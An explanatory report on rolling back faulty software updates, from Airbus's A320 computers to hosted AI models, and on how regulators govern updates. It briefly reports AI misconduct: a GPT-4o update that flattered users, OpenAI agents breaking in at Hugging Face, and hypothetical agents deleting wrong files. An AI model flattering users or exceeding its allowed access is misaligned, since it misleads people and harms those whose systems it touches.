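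Engineers had to carry a device called a data loader into each cockpit and install the old software through a cable. At least one major airline didn't have enough of these devices. At Airbus's first estimate of three hours per plane, an airline with 60 affected jets and four data loaders would need 45 hours, no matter how many engineers it had. Some older aircraft needed a new computer, probably because theirs was the type EASA lists as "non data loadable".

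Nobody has proved that L104 caused the incident. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) blamed intense solar radiation, which can corrupt data by changing a single bit in a chip. But SIDC, the Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, notes that no burst of solar particles was under way at the time. Most specialists therefore suspect a cosmic ray from outside the solar system.

Either kind of particle can strike any aircraft, so a strike alone doesn't explain why the software didn't cope. Daniels (2026), an engineer with nearly 45 years' experience of safety-critical software, explains the usual defences in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* Several computers do the same calculation and outvote one that goes wrong, or the software keeps three copies of important data and repairs a damaged one from the others. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function with neither defence, but he presents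 this as a guess. The NTSB's investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026. In July, EASA still described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

The absence of similar incidents since then wouldn't settle the matter. Even if L104 would have caused an average of one a year across the whole fleet, there would be a 37% chance of none in a given year. Airbus and the regulators were right to act anyway, because they were weighing a few days of delays against the possible loss of an aircraft. They also had an approved earlier version to go back to, and planes can wait safely on the ground while engineers work.

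An airline that rolled these computers back too far would have replaced one nose-down fault with another. Years before, the US Department of Transportation had ordered airlines to upgrade them to at least version L97+, because in older versions a protection system could activate by mistake and keep pushing the nose down.

Reverting to L103+ also meant giving up whatever L104 had improved. Daniels assumes that Airbus will write a new version that restores the lost functions safely. Airlines could install it under EASA's July order, which now allows later versions that Airbus approves, other than L104.

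### What an AI provider has to keep

Rolling back a hosted AI model should be easier than recovering devices by hand, because the provider controls the servers. Even so, OpenAI needed about a day to return all users to the earlier GPT-4o.

To roll back an AI model, a provider has to have kept everything that shaped the old version's answers, including the weights, serving stack, tool descriptions and safety filters. For example, restoring old weights would not have fixed Claude's compiler fault in 2025, because the weights hadn't changed.

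Rolling back only some parts of an update can create a combination that nobody has tested. Suppose a developer releases a new model with a shorter system prompt because the new model no longer needs a warning about medical advice. If engineers restore the old weights but keep the new prompt, the old model runs without the warning it needs. The bootloader MCUboot partly prevents such mismatches on devices with several pieces of firmware. Each piece can list the versions of the others that it needs, and MCUboot won't complete an update that leaves a requirement unmet. AI providers could prevent mismatches by giving each full set of weights, code, prompts and filters a single release number and restoring the whole set together.

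The filters are worth treating separately because the provider may have strengthened them after people found a way to trick the model. Returning to the old filters would then reopen that gap, just as returning to firmware 1.0.0 would reopen the thermostat's input flaw. The provider can keep the new filters with the old weights, but it has to test that pairing before an emergency.

Rollback also requires hardware to run the old version. Large models fill the memory of many expensive chips, so a provider that has moved every server to the new version can't switch back immediately. Keeping some servers on the old version until the soak period ends makes rollback faster, but it ties up those chips. Customers have less control, because they can return to an earlier model only while the provider still offers it.

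### What rollback can't undo

Rollback changes a system's future behavior but doesn't reverse what the faulty version has already done, which can be most of the damage with AI systems.

Rollback fails most clearly when a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can remove the files and release a better version, but people who downloaded the old weights still have them and may have made compressed or retrained versions. No updater can reach those copies, so the developer's only real chance to catch a dangerous fault is before publication.

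Agents can send emails, make payments and delete files. If an agent does harm at a rate of $r$ incidents an hour, the total before the rollback takes effect is

$$r \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{rollback}}).$$

Suppose a company's agents complete 5,000 tasks an hour, and a new version deletes the wrong file in one task out of 500. The company loses ten files an hour. If it notices after three days and takes another day to roll back, it will have lost 960 files. Cutting the rollback to one hour reduces the loss to 730. Noticing after one day instead of three reduces it to 480, even if the rollback still takes a day. So a company that monitors its agents loosely would gain more from better monitoring than from a faster rollback.

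Some actions can be reversed separately from the update. A company can refund a payment, and it can restore a deleted file if it kept a copy. It can't take back an email that someone has read. Restoring the model that OpenAI's agents had used before July 2026 would not have undone their break-in at Hugging Face. In the first days after an update, a cautious operator could keep deleted files for a week before erasing them, delay large payments and have a person approve messages to outsiders.

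Stored memories are a less obvious problem because they remain after a rollback. Many assistants save notes about a user and read them again in later conversations. A flattering version might record that a user has sensibly decided to stop taking a medicine. After the rollback, the old model reads that note and may treat the decision as settled. Deleting every recent memory would remove useful ones too, so the provider should record which version wrote each note and check or remove the faulty version's notes. Users' ratings of the faulty version need the same treatment, because training on them can teach the next model the same fault.

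An update may also convert stored data into a form that the old version can't read. This often happens in AI products that search documents. They turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare those lists to find related texts. Embeddings from two different models generally can't be compared, so a company that has replaced all its old embeddings has to recalculate them before it can go back. It can avoid the delay by keeping both sets until it is sure of the new version. The Android Open Source Project's rule for phones is stricter: an update must not alter any part of storage that the current system is using.

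### Rollback or a forward fix

A company can repair the new version with another update, called a forward fix, instead of rolling back. Nest repaired its thermostats this way, and Android relies on forward fixes when a phone starts but its interface keeps crashing.

The main argument for rollback is that people have already used the old version, so its faults are mostly known. A forward fix is new software written in a hurry, and it may not solve the problem, as Waymo found with its freeway repair of June 2026. However, rolling back may restore a security flaw that the update has revealed to attackers.

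An invented example makes the comparison easier. A thermostat update fixes a security flaw but causes 20 heating failures a day. The maker can roll back in one day and needs ten days for a properly tested repair. It could also release a quick fix after three days, with a 30% chance that the fix doesn't work and customers have to wait for the full repair. If attackers would break into $x$ thermostats a day under the old version, the expected harm is

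$$\text{rollback: } 20 + 9x, \qquad \text{quick fix: } 3 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 7 \times 20 = 102.$$

Rollback is clearly better than the quick fix at two break-ins a day, when it leads to 38 incidents, but much worse at 30 a day, when it leads to 290. The two options are equally bad at about nine break-ins a day, if a break-in is as bad as a night without heating. The calculation also assumes that a failed quick fix does no new harm, which favours the quick fix.

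Rollback is usually safer when the old version has no serious open flaw, its data is still readable and the cause of the fault is unknown. Engineers can go back to L103+ without knowing exactly what is wrong with L104, but they can't reliably repair a fault they don't understand. A forward fix is safer when attackers are already exploiting the old version, when the update has converted data that can't be converted back, or when the fault is small and well understood, such as one wrong line in a configuration file.

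Rolling back also carries risk, because it requires another installation. If the new firmware in Abbott's heart devices had turned out to have a minor fault, bringing every patient back to the clinic to restore the old version would probably have caused about as many complications as the first installation did. Patients would then have needed a third installation when the repaired version was ready.

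Companies can often combine the two, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before rolling the model back. A company can also switch off the faulty function while it decides, as xAI did when it disabled Grok's account on X. This works only if people can manage without the function for a while, as they can with a chatbot but not with a pacemaker.

A repair has to reach the device to work. Many of the computers that crashed after CrowdStrike's Channel File 291 update couldn't restart properly, so the corrected file couldn't reach them until someone repaired them by hand.

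## What regulators require when installed software changes

Airlines could return their A320s to L103+ within days because regulators had already approved that version. A manufacturer releasing a new version may have to satisfy a regulator first. Some laws mainly require proof that an update is authentic, while others require evidence of how the product will behave once the update is running.

### Cars: Regulation 156

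In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a car maker can't sell a new model until an authority has checked an example of it against rules on things such as brakes, steering and emissions, and granted type approval. An update sent three years later can change the brakes or steering that the authority checked. UN Regulation No. 156 deals with this problem. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to Lexploria's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), and covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates.

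The maker first has to show the authority that it has a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. The authority audits the procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It doesn't test every update. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the car maker Stellantis, lists what the maker has to record for each one:

- its purpose;
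- the systems or functions it may affect;
- whether it affects any requirement that a type-approved system has to meet;
- how and under what conditions the car may install it;
- confirmation that it has gone through adequate verification and validation.

If the update affects an approved system, the maker has to go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or ask for new tests. Otherwise the maker can release the update based on its own assessment.

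The regulation also introduced a software identification number, the RXSWIN, where X is the number of another UN regulation. Steering falls under Regulation 79, so a car's steering software would have an R79SWIN. When a software change leads to a new or extended approval, the maker must change the number. An inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the approval documents. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes a paper on interpreting the amended regulation, which requires such a number for every approval that the maker assesses during an update, unless the maker plans no software updates for that system.

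The R79SWIN identifies the approved software but is not a measure of how well that software steers. The number also stays the same after an update that leaves the approval unchanged, so two cars with the same R79SWIN may be running different code.

Regulation 156 therefore requires both kinds of evidence, but is less specific about behaviour. The maker has to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates, and a car whose wireless update fails has to return to the old version or enter a safe state. For behaviour, the regulation requires an assessment and a record that testing took place, but leaves the choice of tests largely to the maker. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, names ISO 24089 in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* as the closest standard for managing updates. Car makers use a separate standard, ISO 26262, to judge whether an electronic fault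 could make a car dangerous. *Analysis on Impact of SUMS(R156) Update on Functional Safety* finds numerous technical challenges in evaluating an update system under both standards.

The duty to look for affected functions is still valuable. Some Jeeps lost drive power after an October 2025 update to the infotainment system. Regulation 156 would have required the maker to check beforehand which other systems the update could affect. That check might have prevented the fault, but only if the maker's engineers had known that the two modules were linked.

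In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, without type approval. The regulator usually examines an update only after something has gone wrong, as it did with the Waymo and Tesla remedies.

### Medical devices: approving the change in advance

The FDA focuses much more on behaviour. A manufacturer generally has to make a new submission when a software change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. This is awkward for software that improves through retraining, which might need a new submission every few months.

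A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review planned changes to a device before the company makes them. The company includes the plan in its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make the listed changes without a new submission for each, provided it follows the plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices two years later and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

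In February 2020, Caption Guidance became one of the first devices authorised with such a plan. The software helps a nurse or doctor position an ultrasound probe and capture usable pictures of the heart. In the main study, eight nurses without ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and cardiologists judged 237 of the scans (98.8%) good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that sets out the measures, acceptance criteria and analysis methods for future changes.

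The right-hand column below shows how the three parts could work for such a device. The details are invented.

| Part of the plan | What the company has to set out | An update to the ultrasound software |
|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | The specific changes it wants to make | Retrain the software on more scans, for the same users and the same purpose |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release the update | Repeat the nurse study with 240 new patients, and allow a loss of at most three percentage points |
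| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Clearer guidance for larger patients, but possibly worse guidance for very thin ones |

Suppose the nurses get 232 usable scans out of 240 with the retrained version. That is only 2.1 points worse than before, but the non-inferiority calculation for two separate groups of patients gives

$$L = -2.1 - 1.96 \times 1.36 \approx -4.8 \text{ points},$$

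so the true loss could plausibly exceed three points, and the company can't release the update. If the new version matched the old with 237 usable scans, $L$ would be about −2.0 and the update would pass. A one-point margin would block even that result, and the company would need about 950 patients for each version to have a fair test.

In either case the FDA would have approved the test before the company saw the result, so the company can't loosen the margin to let a failing update pass. It also can't use the plan to sell a version for patients to use at home. That would change who uses the device, and the plan covers only the changes it lists, so the company would need a new submission.

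The plan doesn't replace proof of authenticity. Separate FDA rules cover the cybersecurity of connected devices, including how companies supply patches.

### Connected products: the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software and a data connection, from routers to toys. Companies have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

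The Act is mainly about security. Manufacturers have to fix vulnerabilities promptly, distribute the fixes securely and protect software against tampering. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they should also offer automatic security updates where users would expect them, with an easy way to switch them off. Products for professional networks, especially in industry, are exempt from the automatic-update provision because an automatic update could interrupt operations.

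Other safety risks mostly fall under other laws. The Cyber Resilience Act would clearly apply if an attacker used a flaw in ENISA's thermostat to turn off the heating. But if a programming mistake drained the battery, as in Nest's case, the harm would seem to fall under the EU's general product safety rules, which apply when no more specific law does.

An update can trigger a new assessment under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that it affects the product's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. The European Commission published guidance on this on 27 July 2026. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide, explains that whether an update qualifies depends on the risk it adds, not its size. A one-line change that opens a new route for attackers could count, while a large security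 patch that adds no new risk generally wouldn't. The Commission's guidance isn't binding and, according to the guide, formally applies only once the Commission has adopted it in every EU language.

The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) describes an industry group's worry that patching an older product would bring the whole product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission clarified that only the substantially modified part would have to comply, which avoids penalising manufacturers for fixing flaws.

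The guidance also tells manufacturers not to repeat tests for aspects that a modification doesn't affect, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). That is reasonable when a thermostat's display runs on its own chip, but riskier when parts interact. Manufacturers have to test their products regularly throughout the support period and consider whether new threats require new tests.

The Act covers hosted AI models only in some cases. It generally excludes software that people reach only through a browser, but it covers remote processing that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer developed that processing or is responsible for it. The Act could therefore cover the servers behind a company's phone app but not the chatbot on its website. Even where it applies, it would mainly address whether someone could break into the service, and would hardly address whether an update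 had made a chatbot flatter its users.

### What the ENISA and ETSI drafts would test

ENISA's advisory recommends "safe update behaviour testing". Manufacturers should check that an update installs properly, works with the versions and configurations they support, doesn't make the system unstable or unavailable, and can be rolled back. ENISA cites CrowdStrike's analysis of Channel File 291 as the reason for the recommendation.

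The recommendation is useful but narrow, since the advisory doesn't cover whether the patch itself is correct. The thermostat example lists 14 security claims, none of them about heating the house. Only two concern what happens once the new firmware starts: that the switch to it is safe and stable, and that the device can recover if it fails. Following the advisory doesn't give a manufacturer a legal presumption that it complies with the Act.

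Harmonised standards can provide that presumption once the EU has officially cited them. ETSI, a European standards body, is drafting many of them. *Resolves RDI 4 5.2.4.7*, by Braun, revises a test in one of the drafts. For each updatable part of the product, the tester tries to install an unsigned update, then one with an invalid signature. The product passes if the installation fails and the user gets a warning about the signature and possible tampering.

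This test is useful because the updater that Notepad++ used in mid-2025 would very probably have failed it. But the test uses only updates with bad signatures, so it would not have caught Nest's faulty firmware, which was correctly signed. It also doesn't require a properly signed update to install, so the tester would need a second test to confirm that genuine fixes install.

ETSI's draft for antivirus products goes much further. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026), dated July, requires manufacturers to validate security updates for "operational correctness" before full deployment. Where technically feasible, they have to

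- release updates in stages;
- check that an update has installed and that the product still works before releasing it widely;
- roll back automatically if the product behaves abnormally;
- stop the rollout automatically if that happens.

This requirement applies in all five of the draft's use cases, from a scanner built into a chat application to software that protects critical infrastructure. In every use case except the simplest, the draft also requires that antivirus software can still receive corrected detection rules after it mistakes part of an operating system update for malware. That could have shortened an outage like the one at the Rhode Island hospital, though it wouldn't have prevented the first mistake.

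The draft could be clearer about whether detection rules need staging. Its authenticity requirement expressly covers both program updates and detection rules, but its staging requirement refers only to "cybersecurity updates", and detection rules follow a separate release schedule that the manufacturer chooses. A manufacturer might therefore argue that a file like Channel File 291 doesn't need staging. That file caused the best-known failure of this kind, so ETSI should clarify the staging requirement before the standard becomes final.

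It may still have time, as CyberInsider reports that ETSI put 17 of these drafts through a public inquiry and that approval procedures run from mid-September to mid-November 2026. By 27 July the EU had cited no harmonised standard under the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so manufacturers could not yet rely on the presumption of conformity for any product.

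### AI models

The EU's AI Act also uses the term "substantial modification", but its test covers more than security. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain regulated products. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on accuracy, robustness, human oversight and cybersecurity. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with those requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment.

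For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in its first assessment. This resembles the FDA's plan, except that many providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so nobody outside the company may have looked at the planned changes.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission is preparing guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on reporting serious incidents, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

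The delay makes little difference to ordinary chatbots, because being asked about medicines doesn't generally make a chatbot a high-risk system. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which require developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce large-scale risks. An update like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which flattered users, could do real harm without posing the kinds of risk those rules are mainly meant for.

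California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The law doesn't require the state's approval or set a level of performance that the model has to reach.

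Developers decide what counts as substantially modified, but SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide, so outsiders can at least compare the rule with what the company does. A developer could reasonably argue that a new system prompt doesn't modify the model. If the law had been in force in July 2025, the code update that restored Grok's discarded instructions might therefore not have required a report.

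New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The final version largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours rather than the 15 days California allows for incidents that pose no imminent danger. Neither state requires anyone to test a new model version against the one it replaces.

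### The regimes compared

| Regime | Proof that the update is authentic | Evidence of how the updated product behaves | Outside approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Required | An assessment of affected functions and a record of testing | If the update affects an approved system |
| FDA change control plan | Covered by separate cybersecurity rules | Tests against criteria set in advance | Once, for the plan |
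| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Required | Mainly security tests; the antivirus draft adds staging and rollback | Only for some products, after a substantial modification |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Part of the cybersecurity requirements, which compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy | Accuracy and robustness, among others | For some systems, after a substantial modification |
| California and New York | Not required for updates | Published assessments of catastrophic risk | None |

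Requirements for evidence about behaviour are weakest for the products that change most often. A company that retrains heart ultrasound software must meet criteria that a regulator has reviewed, but a company can usually change the instructions of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users after passing only its own release checks.

### Pre-approved plans or fresh approval

When an update needs new approval, someone who doesn't profit from its release reviews the finished version. The reviewer may notice a badly chosen test or a risk that the company overlooked. The disadvantage is that people continue to use the old version during the review. For an ordinary clearance, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company.

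Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the update fixes and what a faulty one could do. Suppose an update would prevent $s$ injuries a day and the review takes $d$ days. The update is faulty with probability $q$, the reviewer catches a faulty one with probability $c$, and a faulty release would cause $H$ injuries before the company could reverse it. Fresh approval then prevents more harm than it causes if, roughly,

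$$q\,c\,H > s\,d.$$

If the update would prevent one injury every ten days, delaying it 90 days for review would allow nine injuries. With a 2% chance of a fault and a 50% chance that the reviewer finds it, fresh approval is worth the delay only if a faulty release would injure more than 900 people. A company that starts with a small canary group and can roll back within hours could keep injuries from a faulty release far below 900. The number may be much higher for an implanted device, where each reversal requires another risky visit to the clinic.

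A pre-approved plan avoids most of the delay of reviewing each change separately and keeps part of the benefit, because the reviewer still examines the test. It also removes an incentive to hold back improvements. If every small improvement needs its own application, a company may save them up for one large release, which is harder to test and to diagnose when it fails.

A mistake in a plan affects every update made under it. If the FDA and a company agreed on a one-day test and overlooked a fault that takes longer to appear, every later update with that fault would still pass. Small permitted losses in performance can also add up across updates, so a plan should require each update to be compared with both the version the FDA authorised and the previous version.

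The case for plans is strongest when the company can list the changes in advance, measure their effects and undo them. Retraining ultrasound software that has one narrow purpose meets these conditions fairly well. Changes to the purpose or intended users don't meet them and should go back to the regulator.

A general chatbot is the hardest case for both approaches. Its developer can't list everything retraining might change, as the emergent misalignment experiments showed, so a plan with a few acceptance criteria could miss the most important effects. A reviewer with three months and no complete specification could miss them too, and the developer might have several more updates waiting by the time the review ends.

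Regulators could improve on both by keeping a hidden set of tests and running it on a sample of the updates that companies release under their plans. Companies couldn't tune their models to tests they had never seen, and testing would delay a selected update by days instead of months.
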